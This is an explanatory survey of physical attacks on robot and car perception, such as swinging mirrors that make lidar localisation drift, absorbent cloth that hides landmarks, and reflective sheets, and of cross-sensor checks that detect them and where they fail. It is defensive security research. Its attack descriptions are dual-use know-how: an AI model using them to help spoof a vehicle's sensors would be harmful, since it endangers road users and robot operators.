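A robot indoors usually has no satellite positioning. It works out its movement by aligning each new scan with the previous ones or with a stored map. If it builds the map at the same time, engineers call this SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping). The software pairs each point pᵢ in the new scan with a point qᵢ in the reference and looks for the rotation R and the shift t that minimise

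Σ wᵢ ‖R pᵢ + t − qᵢ‖²

where wᵢ is the weight of each pair. The calculation assumes that the surroundings stand still. Suppose a robot is not moving, all the weights are equal, and a tenth of the points belong to a reflection that has moved by 20 cm since the last scan. If the software finds no rotation, the best shift is the average over all points, 2 cm, and the robot concludes that it has moved.

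Most SLAM programs discard pairs that lie too far apart, so a reflection that jumps across the room does little damage, while one that drifts slowly can pass as real. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorDrift*, exploited this with a mirror that swings from side to side. They first simulated the mirror on one recorded route, then tested a real one outdoors with a lidar mounted on an electric wheelchair. The table gives the root-mean-square position errors for three SLAM programs:

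| Program | Simulation, no mirror | Simulation, random position | Simulation, optimised position | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 0.06 m | 0.43 m | 3.31 m | 6.03 m |
| FAST-LIO2 | 0.20 m | 0.43 m | 2.29 m | 3.46 m |
| GLIM | 0.21 m | 0.55 m | 2.90 m | 4.77 m |

FAST-LIO2 and GLIM also use an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, but their position estimates were still off by several metres. The outdoor lidar's pulse fingerprinting did not protect against the mirror, as expected. The team thinks the outdoor errors were larger partly because this lidar has a narrower field of view, so the mirror filled more of the scan.

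The outdoor figures come from a single course, and the team does not report how much the results varied between runs. The team recorded sensor data along a set route, so the errors measure how far off the software's estimate of the wheelchair's position was, not how far a robot steering by that estimate would have strayed. The mirror also has to be close to the route. Someone had to swing it by hand because of the wind, so this version could not be left unattended.

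Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DisorientLiDAR*, removed points instead of adding them. They used copies of three neural networks that align scans to find the landmarks each relies on most, then covered those landmarks with cloth that absorbs infrared light. On KITTI recordings with the landmarks deleted, the most robust network, GeoTransformer, aligned 78.9% of scan pairs to within 0.3 m and half a degree, down from 94.4%. Hiding random places had less effect.

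In a test with real cloth and a 16-line lidar, hiding one landmark increased GeoTransformer's error in aligning one pair of scans from 0.13 to 5.95 m. The team chose a place where the alignment was especially vulnerable and assumed no satellite positioning was available, so the result is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

Autoware locates a vehicle without such a network, by comparing each lidar scan with the statistical distribution of points in a stored map. When Lao and colleagues deleted six regions at a crossroads from its lidar data, its position estimate was off by 0.28 m and later by 0.5 m. The estimate returned to normal after the vehicle left the area, with help from satellite positioning.

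The two studies seem to disagree about how much missing points matter. In Nagata and colleagues' simulation, the points that the mirror blocked changed the error by at most about 12 cm, and the reflections caused nearly all the rest. The results probably differ because conventional programs average over many points, while the networks depend on a few strong matches. For a robot with conventional software, a moving reflection is probably a greater danger than missing points. Neither team tested a single-plane lidar. Its scans contain far fewer points, so one mirror might fill a larger share of each scan.

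### How a position error moves an obstacle

A lidar measures an obstacle's position p relative to the robot. To enter it in the map, the software calculates

m = R p + t

where R and t now stand for the robot's estimated heading and position. If t is wrong by half a metre, every new obstacle lands half a metre from its true place. A heading error matters more with distance. The Autoware test also produced an angular error of 2.87°, which would shift an object 20 m away by about 1 m if it were entirely in the heading.

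The robot may then draw a known wall a second time in its occupancy grid, half a metre into the corridor, and treat the corridor as blocked. It also traces its beams from the wrong starting point, so they can appear to pass through a cell where a shelf stands, and the robot marks that cell as free.

The robot can still avoid the shelf if it is in view, because the latest scan gives the correct distance to it regardless of the map. The danger is greater for things the robot can locate only from its map, such as a staircase below the scan plane, a forbidden zone or a pallet no longer in view. For a car, these can include a lane boundary. Nagata and colleagues use 0.29 m as the sideways error at which a car leaves its lane on an urban road, and the second Autoware error would exceed that if it were sideways.

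A safety scanner does not depend on the map either, so it would still protect people near a lost robot but would not stop the robot at the top of the stairs.

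## How does comparing independent sensors reveal the deception?

A lidar should measure the distance to a painted wall or a striped fence correctly even when a camera gets it wrong. A cross-sensor check compares readings from independent sensors and raises an alarm when they disagree in this way.

### The procedure

Suppose the software checks a lidar against a stereo camera:

1. It corrects for time. A lidar that turns ten times a second needs 0.1 seconds for a scan, so some points are older than the camera image. A car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 m in that time, and the software shifts each point accordingly.
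2. It converts each lidar point p to the camera's coordinates, q = R p + t. R and t now describe how the lidar is turned and shifted relative to the camera. If R is wrong by half a degree, a point 20 m away moves 17 cm sideways, and the software may compare a post with the wall behind it.
3. It predicts what the camera should measure. A point at q = (X, Y, Z) should appear in the left image at fX/Z and fY/Z, with a disparity of fB/Z.
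4. It compares this prediction with the disparity that the camera measured there.
5. It raises an alarm if the difference stays above a threshold in most of several successive frames.
6. It chooses a response, such as slowing down.

The threshold has to allow for ordinary errors. If a is the predicted value, b is the measured one, and σ_a and σ_b are their typical errors (standard deviations), the software can calculate

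z = |a − b| / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)

If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, z exceeds 3 only about 0.3% of the time without a deception.

### A worked case

A stereo camera reports a surface at 5.25 m, and a lidar reports it at 7 m. As in the earlier examples, the camera has a focal length of 700 pixels and a baseline of 0.12 m. Its typical disparity error is half a pixel, and the lidar's typical distance error is 3 cm.

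A distance of 7 m corresponds to a disparity of 12 pixels, but the camera measured 16. At 7 m, the lidar's 3 cm error corresponds to only 0.05 pixels, so the combined error is still about half a pixel. The 4-pixel difference therefore gives a z of about 8, which is too large for ordinary errors to explain.

The calculation doesn't show which sensor is wrong, but the software could check the stereo matching costs for evidence. If a disparity of 12 pixels fits almost as well as 16, the surface probably has a repeating pattern and the lidar is right.

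The check weakens with distance. At 42 m, an error of one pixel can double the measured distance, but z is only about 2, so the software raises no alarm.

Waiting for the sensors to disagree in several frames reduces false alarms. If independent random errors cause a disagreement in 1% of frames, at least four disagreements in five frames happen by chance about five times in 100 million. But a poorly calibrated camera can disagree with the lidar in every frame, and then waiting doesn't help. Waiting also delays detection, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 4 m between the first frame and the fourth.

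In this case the robot can use the nearer distance until it knows more. A warehouse cart loses little by stopping early, but on a motorway a sudden stop may be what the attacker wants, so slowing gently is often better. Yahia and colleagues suggest reducing speed or lowering the confidence in the doubtful object until later measurements resolve the conflict. They warn against discarding an object that only one sensor detects, because a camera in poor light can miss a real obstacle that the lidar detects.

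### Why sensor fusion is not a check

Sensor fusion combines the data of several sensors into one estimate, and it can hide a conflict in the process. A common method weights each distance by the inverse of its squared error:

Z = (Z₁/σ₁² + Z₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

At 5.25 m, half a pixel of disparity corresponds to a depth error of about 16 cm. With this error for the stereo camera and 3 cm for the lidar, the formula gives a fused distance of 6.94 m. It also gives this distance a typical error slightly below 3 cm, smaller than that of either sensor alone, even though the two sensors disagree by 1.75 m.

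Here the result is nearly correct because the lidar reading has the most weight and happens to be right. If a mirror had caused a false lidar reading, the same weights would have pulled the result towards the false distance.

Combining detections has a similar problem. If the system reports an object whenever either detector does, one deceived sensor is enough to create a phantom, as in Kobayashi and colleagues' simulation with the reflective sheet. Requiring both detectors to agree lets one deceived sensor hide an obstacle. A check that compares the sensors reports their disagreement, which the planner can treat as a warning.

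Fusion still helps in many cases. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that earlier lidar spoofing attacks could not disrupt camera-lidar fusion, though an attack designed to account for the camera's view could. *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks by Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), describes fusion as a serious obstacle to attacks on a single sensor. But of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation that it analyses, only four had been tested against a system with fusion. The other 55 may therefore succeed less often against vehicles that combine sensors than their reported success rates suggest.

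### What each sensor should register

A check works only if the deception affects the two sensors differently. In this table, T marks results from tests described in this or earlier sections, and P marks expectations based on the sensor's physics.

| Deception | Lidar | Single camera | Stereo camera | Radar | Ultrasonic | Thermal camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retroreflective strip | T: halo of false points | T: bright shape under headlights | P: strip at its true distance | P: no halo | P: no halo | P: no halo; a person nearby stands out |
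| Reflective sheet on the ground | T: gap that some detectors report as a car | T: no car (simulation) | P: reflected scene, apparently below the road | P: no obstacle | P: no obstacle | P: patch of a different temperature |
| Mirror that creates a phantom | T: object behind the mirror | P: reflected object, framed by the mirror | P: object in the same false place | P: possibly the same phantom | P: the mirror, or nothing | T: no warm object |
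| Mirror that hides an obstacle | T: free space | P: reflected road or sky | P: reflected road or sky | P: possibly free space | P: the mirror, or nothing | T: the mirror, as a cool surface |
| Painted scene | T: wall | T: open road, for some cars | P: wall, if the picture has enough detail | P: wall, faint if made of foam or paper | P: wall, at short range | P: surface without the heat pattern of a real road |
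| Repeating pattern | P: true distance | P: pattern without a distance | T: surface too near or too far away | P: true distance | P: true distance, at short range | P: surface without a distance |

Painted scenes and repeating patterns are the easiest to expose, because any sensor that times its own signal can measure the distance to the surface. *PHANTOM* (2025), which deceived cameras with anamorphic art (pictures that look right from one viewpoint), proposes redundant sensors as a future defence.

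Phantoms created by mirrors are harder to detect by comparing sensors, because a mirror redirects visible light in the same way as laser light. A stereo camera that looks into the mirror should place the reflected car in the same place as the lidar does, because the position of a mirror image does not depend on the observer. The metal coating also reflects radio waves, so radar may register the same phantom. Yahia and colleagues describe their phantom as visible only to the lidar and expect a camera to contradict it, but this happens only if the camera looks past the mirror or its software recognises the object as a reflection.

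Similarly, a mirror that blocks the lidar's view of the cone also blocks the view from a camera mounted close by. The camera image could still show the mirror's edges, or a piece of road that doesn't match its surroundings.

For a small indoor robot, an ultrasonic sensor may be the cheapest check on mirrors and glass doors. The software predicts the ultrasonic reading from the nearest lidar point within the ultrasonic sensor's arc. If the robot faces a mirror 0.8 m away, the lidar may register the robot's own reflection at 1.6 m, while the sound bounces off the glass and gives 0.8 m. The robot should stop when the ultrasonic reading is shorter than predicted like this. A longer reading than predicted is weaker evidence, because thick cloth absorbs sound and a slanted surface can deflect it.

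### Comparing two depth maps

*Seeing is Not Always Believing* (Liu and Park, 2021) presents LIFE, an early system of this type that looks for inconsistencies between camera images and lidar data. *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a check that closely follows the procedure above.

Their software needs one lidar and two cameras. PSMNet, a neural network that the Florida team later deceived with repeating patterns, calculates a disparity for every pixel. The software converts the lidar's distances to disparities and compares the two maps wherever the lidar has a point. A pixel counts as inconsistent if the disparities differ by more than three pixels and by more than 5%, much as in the D1-all score.

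The software then calculates the share of inconsistent pixels in the whole image. The team set the threshold for this share using recordings without attacks, after choosing how many of those recordings could exceed it. The share was below 20% in most normal recordings and above 25% in most attacked ones.

The team tested the method on 1,000 sets of KITTI recordings. It simulated an attack on the lidar by inserting a false object about the width of a lane, and an attack on a camera by adding a large spot of glare. With the false-alarm rate set to zero, the method detected 99.46% of the attacks on average. Allowing 5% false alarms raised this only to 99.91%. A version with three cameras and no lidar detected between 99.94% and 100% of them.

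Comparing whole objects worked much worse than comparing pixels. Checking the boxes from a lidar detector against those from a camera detector revealed only 60% to 65% of the attacks, because the glare often covered no car or only part of one. Software can compare pixels even where it recognises no object, such as on a painted wall.

These rates don't apply to printed patterns or reflective strips. The smallest glare spot covered almost a quarter of the image when it was fully in view, whereas a striped board may cover very little. Suppose 8% of the pixels normally disagree and the threshold is 20%. A board that fills 5% of the compared pixels raises the total to at most 13%, which is too low to trigger the alarm. A separate threshold for each region of the image would help, but it would have to allow for more noise.

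The rule also misses some stereo errors. For the camera in the worked case, an object beyond 28 m has a disparity below three pixels. If the camera overestimates the object's distance, the disparity falls by less than three pixels however far away the camera places it, so the rule never counts the error. Mounting the cameras further apart would extend this 28 m limit.

### Finding the deceived sensor

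With a fourth sensor, the same method can identify which one is wrong. The team used a lidar and three cameras and calculated three depth maps, each relative to camera 3:

| Comparison | Lidar deceived | Camera 1 deceived | Camera 2 deceived | Camera 3 deceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar map and camera 1 map | conflict | conflict | agreement | conflict |
| Lidar map and camera 2 map | conflict | agreement | conflict | conflict |
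| Camera 1 map and camera 2 map | agreement | conflict | conflict | conflict |

Each column has a different pattern of conflicts, so the software can use the pattern to identify the deceived sensor. On average, it identified the correct sensor in 98.15% of cases when the designated false-alarm rate was 1%, and in 95.75% when it was 5%. More generally, with one lidar and n cameras, the method can identify up to n − 2 deceived sensors.

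With three cameras, the method assumes that at most one sensor is wrong. A repeating pattern can break this assumption because all the cameras view the same stripes. If both camera maps contain roughly the same false distance, they match each other but not the lidar, so the software identifies the lidar as faulty even though it is the only sensor that measured the distance correctly. Considering how each sensor could have failed is therefore safer than relying on a majority vote.

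### Checking the driving software against the camera

Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024) developed PhyScout, which compares what the driving software reports with what should then happen in the camera image, rather than comparing two sensors directly.

The software picks out keypoints, small details such as corners that it can find again in the next image. From their movement over several frames, it calculates where they are in space and predicts where they should appear next. It uses these predictions to test both kinds of obstacle error:

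- **Phantom:** PhyScout assumes that the keypoints inside the reported box are as far away as the reported object. Suppose the box is at 10 m, but the camera actually views a kerb 40 m away. After the car has driven 1 m, a keypoint 100 pixels from the centre of the image should have moved outwards by 11 pixels, but it has moved by less than 3.
- **Hidden obstacle:** If a reported object suddenly disappears, PhyScout predicts where its box should be. If the old keypoints still appear there, the object probably still exists, and PhyScout raises an alarm.

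In the second case, PhyScout works only if the driving software has detected the obstacle at least once. If a mirror or painted wall hides the obstacle throughout the approach, PhyScout has no earlier box to track.

Xu and colleagues ran most tests in CARLA with Apollo, another open-source driving system, and inserted false data directly into the software's messages. PhyScout detected all the attack types they tried, in 55 to 75 ms. Apollo took 208 ms to turn a false detection into a control command, so PhyScout could detect the attack before Apollo issued the command. The check ran on an ordinary processor and used about 8% of its capacity while the car was moving.

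The team also drove a small robot with a RealSense camera at 1 m/s towards printed stop signs, starting 5 m away. Some signs were normal, and others carried a pattern that made the detector miss them. PhyScout detected the attack every time, in about 80 ms, and raised no false alarms. There were few runs, with 20 trials mentioned in the paper's set-up and 10 in its results. The deceived camera also supplied the keypoints, so the test shows that PhyScout can expose a deceived detector, but not that it can find a wrong lidar distance on a real robot.

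The method could also help a robot that has lost its position. When the researchers shifted the car's reported position slightly in each frame, the keypoints no longer appeared where PhyScout predicted, and the error score rose to 132, well above the threshold of 40. A swinging mirror causes a similar drift in lidar-based localisation, and keypoints elsewhere in the camera's view should reveal it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues' survey suggests that consistency checks work best outdoors, where there are many features to compare; a corridor with bare walls has fewer.

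Xu and colleagues also considered attackers who know the method. In one KITTI frame, an attacker had to move more than 62% of the keypoints to cause a false alarm, and small optimised patches hardly changed the error. Both tests examined attempts to raise the error, but an attacker who wants to avoid detection has to keep it low.

### Looking for heat

Yahia and colleagues also tested a thermal camera on their mirrors. When the lidar registered a phantom car, the thermal image showed no warm object there, only the temperature of the surroundings. When a mirror hid the traffic cone, the mirror appeared as a cool rectangle against the warmer asphalt.

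A thermal camera complements a lidar particularly well for detecting mirrors. The team's mirrors had a silver layer behind glass, and glass blocks most of the long-wave infrared light that thermal cameras record. The camera therefore records mainly the heat of the glass and hardly any of the reflected scene. A polished metal sheet has no glass in front of it, so it could also reflect the scene's heat.

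The team shows example images but gives no detection rate or number of trials. The test confirms that the difference can be visible in dry weather, but it doesn't measure how often software would recognise it. Yahia and colleagues point out that the contrast can disappear when the mirror and road have similar temperatures, and that the low resolution of thermal cameras makes small or distant mirrors hard to detect.

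Finding a cool rectangle is stronger evidence than finding no heat, because real objects can also be at the temperature of their surroundings. The strength of the evidence from missing heat depends on the object. If a thermal camera detects 95% of pedestrians at a given distance, it misses one in 20, so finding no heat makes a pedestrian 20 times less likely relative to empty space. If it detects only 40% of cardboard boxes, finding no heat makes a box only about 1.7 times less likely, so the robot should keep treating the place as possibly occupied.

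### Several lidars on one car

Two lidars of the same type share many weaknesses. A reflective sheet on the ground leaves a gap in both scans, and a retroreflective strip can overload both receivers. Mounting the lidars in different positions still makes them somewhat independent. In a 2025 simulation, using several lidars on one car reduced successful hiding attacks by up to 83%. That figure is the best case, and because it is a relative reduction, it doesn't show how many attacks still succeeded.

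Yahia and colleagues suggest placing lidars apart as a possible defence against mirrors, but have not tested it. The geometry shows when it should work. Two lidars that both look into a flat mirror place the phantom at the same point, so their agreement proves nothing. But their lines of sight pass through different parts of the mirror. If the lidars are a distance b apart, parallel to the mirror, these parts are separated by

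s = b · d₂ / (d₁ + d₂)

where d₁ is the distance from the lidars to the mirror and d₂ the distance from the mirror to the phantom. With lidars 1.5 m apart, a mirror 8 m away and a phantom 5 m behind it, s is 1.5 × 5/13, or about 58 cm. If the mirror is narrower than that, no point of the phantom is visible to both lidars at once.

The second lidar's beams may then pass through the place where the first one reports a car and hit the road behind it. A real car would have blocked them. If the software merges the two point clouds right away, it keeps the phantom's points and loses this contradiction. It needs to compare the scans before combining them and record which lidar found each region empty.

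### Scans from other vehicles

Another car can view the same place from a very different angle. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (2023) proposes comparing a vehicle's lidar scan with scans from its neighbours. The method assumes that an attacker can usually deceive only one vehicle at a time. Miroslav Pajic makes a similar argument in Duke University's *WARNING*, adding that different makes of car may run different software.

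This assumption suits a laser that someone has to aim at a moving car, but it is less convincing for passive attacks. A reflective sheet or painted wall stays in place and can deceive every vehicle that approaches from the same direction, so five cars in a queue may provide little more evidence than one. A car coming from the side is more useful because it may see the back of a painted wall or the empty road where a mirror creates a phantom.

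The vehicles also have to know their positions and headings accurately. If the neighbour's estimated heading is wrong by 1°, an object 40 m from it appears 70 cm out of place. Zhang, Luo and colleagues add that such schemes depend on good communication and on trust, since another car could send false data. A neighbour may not be there when the robot needs it, unlike a second sensor on the same vehicle.

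### Checks inside one sensor

Software can also check whether one sensor's data are consistent over time or with the laws of optics. This requires no second sensor or calibration between sensors, but the deception may affect all the data the check uses.

*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) describes 3D-TC2, a system that uses motion over time to detect spoofing. A neural network predicts from earlier lidar scans what should occupy each cell of a map. If the detector reports a car where the network predicted only background, the system raises an alarm.

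They inserted false objects into single scans from nuScenes. The check flagged 98% of the false cars that had deceived a detector. For false pedestrians, it flagged only 57% when the detector was PointPillars and 47% when it was SECOND. It could process about 41 scans a second, based partly on published running times for the networks. The network's prediction matched at most 10% of the cells in the boxes of real cyclists, so a rule that requires a majority would probably reject many real cyclists.

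Testing with false objects that appear in only one scan favours this method, because those objects are absent from earlier scans. A mirror phantom appears in scan after scan, so the network soon starts to predict it. You et al. themselves expect 3D-TC2 to miss an obstacle that stays hidden throughout the approach.

*ADoPT*, by Cho, Cao and colleagues, applies the same idea to individual points. It estimates how points move from one scan to the next and looks for clusters with no plausible origin in the previous scan. In Bouferroum and colleagues' study, this test did not flag mirror phantoms.

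Other checks use the shadow that a solid object should leave in the point cloud. You et al. quote detection rates of 94.5% for CARLO and 94% for Shadow-Catcher against injected laser points, but neither detected mirror phantoms reliably. According to Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, laser attacks designed to match the camera's view can get past both, and possibly past LIFE.

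Camera checks can use motion too. *That Person Moves Like A Car* describes PercepGuard, which tests whether an object moves as its reported category would. It detected 99% of attacks that took the defence into account, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. That rate is high for everyday driving. If one object in 10,000 were a deception, only about one alarm in 500 would be genuine. PercepGuard also has little motion to test when the object stands still, as real traffic cones and painted walls do.

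Checks that use a single sensor work best when they target the physics of a particular deception, as MirrorGuard does for reflections and BBValidator does for empty boxes. They can also help identify which measurement is suspect when sensors are compared. For example, if a lidar and a thermal camera disagree about a car, and MirrorGuard has found a bright, flat surface in front of it, the lidar is more likely to be wrong.

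## When does comparing sensors fail?

A cross-sensor check raises no alarm if both sensors are wrong in the same way, and raises a false alarm if they disagree for ordinary reasons. After a correct alarm, the vehicle still has to decide how to respond.

### One cause for two errors

Suppose a camera and a lidar are each deceived in 1% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.01% of cases. If a single cause also deceives both at once in 0.2% of cases, which engineers call a common-cause failure, both are wrong in about 0.21% of cases, 21 times as often. The shared cause accounts for nearly all of these cases, so halving each sensor's own error rate would hardly change the total. A third sensor with the same weakness would not remove the 0.2%.

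Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, express the same effect through the correlation ρ between the two errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. If each system fails with a small probability p, both fail with a probability of about

ρp + p²

With p = 1% and ρ = 0.2, this is again 0.21%.

In experiments with neural networks that classify small images, the failures of two networks trained on the same handwritten letters had a correlation ρ of 0.71. Training them on separate sets of letters lowered it to 0.58, while giving them different architectures made almost no difference. The correlation was lowest, about 0.24, when each network viewed a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, a rough stand-in for different sensors. If each network failed 1% of the time, even that correlation would make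 joint failures 25 times as common as they would be if the failures were independent.

Evidence from real sensors comes from Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same nuScenes recordings and noted which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the share that both would have missed if their errors were independent:

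| Distance | Missed by camera | Missed by lidar | Missed by both | Missed by both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |

The overall figures correspond to a correlation of about 0.4 between the two sensors' misses. Distance explains part of this, since both sensors have trouble with faraway objects. But even within 10 m, both sensors missed the same object 1.8 times as often as they would if their misses were independent. No attacker was involved, so the figures show that the same objects tend to be difficult for both sensors, but they don't show that the same deceptions work on both.

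Software can also give sensors a shared cause of failure. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that when a system merges camera, radar and lidar into one channel, the sensors overlap but are not independent. If the software needs all three, mud on the camera lens can spoil the whole result.

Independence is also hard to prove. Gottschalk and his co-authors calculate that showing a low enough correlation takes about as much data as directly testing the complete system, work that redundancy was supposed to save.

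### Deceiving camera and lidar together

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, looked for a single object that both the camera and LiDAR detectors would miss. They altered the shapes of ordinary roadside objects, because shape affects both the camera image and the LiDAR point cloud, while a sticker changes only the image. They had full knowledge of the detectors.

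In rendered versions of recorded road scenes, the camera-lidar systems missed the altered objects more than 91% of the time. In a miniature physical scene, one system missed an altered traffic cone at 18 of 20 positions, although it had detected a normal cone at 19 of them. In simulation, the Apollo driving system hit the altered cone in all 100 drives and never hit the normal one. The team did not test the complete attack on a real vehicle. Smoothing the sensor data reduced the attack's success rate only to 66%, though it did not make normal objects harder to detect.

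Here the detectors for both sensors failed to recognise the cone, although the sensors measured its distance correctly. The cone still reflects laser pulses, and a stereo camera should place it where the lidar does, so a check that compares distances would correctly find that they agree. An occupancy grid should still mark the cone's cells as occupied, so a planner that steers around anything solid is more likely to avoid the cone than one that waits for a label.

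A second approach deceives only the lidar but keeps the false points consistent with the camera image. With a single camera, false points anywhere along the line of sight to a real car match the car in the image. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared such points with ones placed without regard to the camera. The inconsistent points succeeded less than 5% of the time against most of the fusion systems, while the consistent ones worked against all eight algorithms in the study, three of which used only lidar.

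The team could create a phantom near almost every real car 15 to 40 m away. But it counted a car as vulnerable if at least one of many combinations of point count and distance worked, so this isn't the success rate of a single attempt. The physical test used a laser and a stationary target lidar. When the team fed altered recordings to Apollo, the software braked for the phantom and stopped in its lane.

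Hallyburton and colleagues did not test LIFE, the camera-lidar check by Liu and Park, against these spoofed points. A dense stereo depth map should expose them, because it gives the real car's distance as well as its direction. Radar should also expose them, unless an attacker spoofs it too.

In *Cross-Modal Phantom* (April 2026), Khan and Hasan inserted a picture of a car or pedestrian into recorded KITTI images and a matching cluster of points into the lidar data, so that both sensors showed the same false object. The detector reported the phantom in 176 of 200 car scenes and 166 of 200 pedestrian scenes, or 85.5% overall. They did not build a physical attack, which would have to keep the two signals aligned in space and time while the vehicle moves.

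The study also lacks a comparison with the lidar points alone. The detector was based on PointPillars, which can report phantoms without any camera data, so the matching picture may have contributed little. The 85.5% therefore shows that agreement between the sensors did not prevent the phantom, but not that it caused the phantom.

A roadside mirror is the closest passive equivalent, because a camera and a lidar can both record the same reflected car in the same direction. The mirror experiments did not measure how often a system that combines both sensors would treat the reflection as a real car.

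### Disagreement without an attacker

The nuScenes comparison also shows roughly how often sensors disagree in normal traffic. Exactly one of the two detectors found the object in 31% of all cases and in almost 24% of those within 10 m. Some of these misses were probably detections with slightly misplaced boxes, because a box counted only if it overlapped the real object by a minimum amount. The rate also depends on the type of object. Only the camera detector found 16.8% of traffic cones, compared with 2.9% of trucks, so a check that flags anything the lidar misses as suspicious would often flag real cones.

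Comparing distances instead of detected objects avoids some of these conflicts but not those with a physical cause. At a glass door, an ultrasonic sensor measures the distance to the pane, while a lidar may measure the distance to the wall behind it, and both readings are correct. Dust can produce lidar returns in empty air that a radar doesn't register, and dirt on a sensor's window leaves a blind patch that moves with the vehicle.

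Rain weakens the lidar's returns and turns the road into a mirror. Capraru, Lupu and colleagues, in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving*, use this model for the strength of a return from a diffuse surface:

P = (ρ / z²) · exp(−0.02 R^0.6 z)

Here ρ is the reflectivity of the surface, z its distance in metres and R the rainfall in millimetres per hour. At 20 m, rain of 10 mm per hour reduces the signal to about a fifth of its dry-air strength, and 30 mm per hour reduces it to about a twentieth.

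A film of water on the road reflects lidar beams away from the sensor. In heavy rain, the number of road points beyond 12 m fell by more than 90%, which left gaps like the shadows of solid objects. A reflective sheet on the ground leaves the same kind of gap. If the check treats missing road points as a conflict with the camera, it will raise false alarms all along a wet street, but if it ignores them, it loses a clue that could reveal the sheet.

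Comparing sensors can also fail when they view the scene from different positions. A lidar on the roof can measure the road behind a low wall that blocks the view of a camera near the bumper. Software that projects the lidar's points into the camera image then compares the lidar's measurements of the road with the camera's view of the wall. The software should compare only places that both sensors can see, but it needs a correct model of the scene to identify them.

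*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a survey of camera, lidar and radar faults, explains why calibration drift is hard to notice. Vibration or heat slowly turns a sensor in its mount, yet each sensor still appears to work normally when checked alone. Only comparing sensors reveals the drift, so an alarm can mean either spoofing or a sensor that has moved. The pattern of conflicts can help tell them apart, because a turned camera shifts the whole image consistently, whereas a mirror or striped board affects one region.

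The survey comes with software that simulates timing faults, including delays of one to eight frames, or 0.1 to 0.8 seconds for a sensor that records ten frames a second. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 to 11 m in that time. A camera can also freeze and keep delivering its last good image. Checking timestamps and looking for repeated frames should catch many of these faults before distances are compared.

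### The cost of false alarms

Even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms because a robot compares its sensors so often. At ten comparisons per second, it makes 36,000 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% gives 36 false alarms an hour. A threshold of z = 3, which random errors exceed about 0.3% of the time, would give about 100. If the software checks 100 regions of the scene separately at the 0.1% rate, it gives 3,600.

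Real deceptions are presumably rare. If a vehicle encountered one every 10,000 hours, 36 false alarms an hour would add up to 360,000 for each real deception, and an operator would switch the check off long before then.

Waiting for several conflicts in a row makes false alarms rare if the errors are independent. Three consecutive errors then have a probability of one in a billion, which gives a false alarm about once in 28,000 hours. But errors may persist, for example at a wet patch or a glass door. If each error has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, the average error lasts ten frames, and the same 36 wrong comparisons an hour form 3.6 episodes. About 81% of these last at least three frames, which still gives roughly three false alarms an hour.

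To reduce this to one in 100 hours, the software would have to wait for 57 frames. That takes almost six seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 79 m.

Distance travelled is a better guide than the number of frames to how much new information a robot has gathered. In their estimate of how much test data a car needs, Gottschalk and colleagues assume that images less than a metre apart are strongly correlated and that images more than 10 m apart have little correlation. These distances are a rule of thumb rather than a measurement, but they show why another hundred scans of the same glass door give a parked cart almost no new information.

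Some sensor errors fluctuate, so waiting for more readings does not resolve them. According to Capraru and colleagues, the number of lidar points on a car 13 m away varied between about 50 and 100 as the rainfall changed. A check that relies on steady data must then either tolerate more variation, which lets some phantoms through, or raise more false alarms. Adapting the threshold to the weather would help, but an attacker could wait for rain, when the threshold would be looser.

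### Choosing which sensor to believe

A disagreement doesn't show which sensor is wrong, and the simplest rules avoid the question. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of real obstacles and reports a phantom in 1% of empty scenes, with independent errors:

| Rule | Missed obstacles | Phantoms | What an attacker can do by deceiving one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if either sensor reports an obstacle | 0.01% | 1.99% | halt the vehicle |
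| Stop only if both report one | 1.99% | 0.01% | hide a hazard |

The first rule suits a slow cart with nobody behind it, since an unnecessary stop does little harm, but it also lets someone block a corridor with one mirror. The second rule is hard to justify for any vehicle that could hit a person.

With more sensors, a robot can use rules that require only some of them to agree, such as stopping when two out of five report an obstacle. In the experiment with digits, stricter rules quickly lost correct answers. At least one of the five networks was right for 97% of the digits, at least three for 82%, and all five for 39%.

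Systems that fuse the data first may follow one of these rules even if no one chose it. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) found that existing fusion methods detected no objects when every lidar point was missing, even though the camera still worked.

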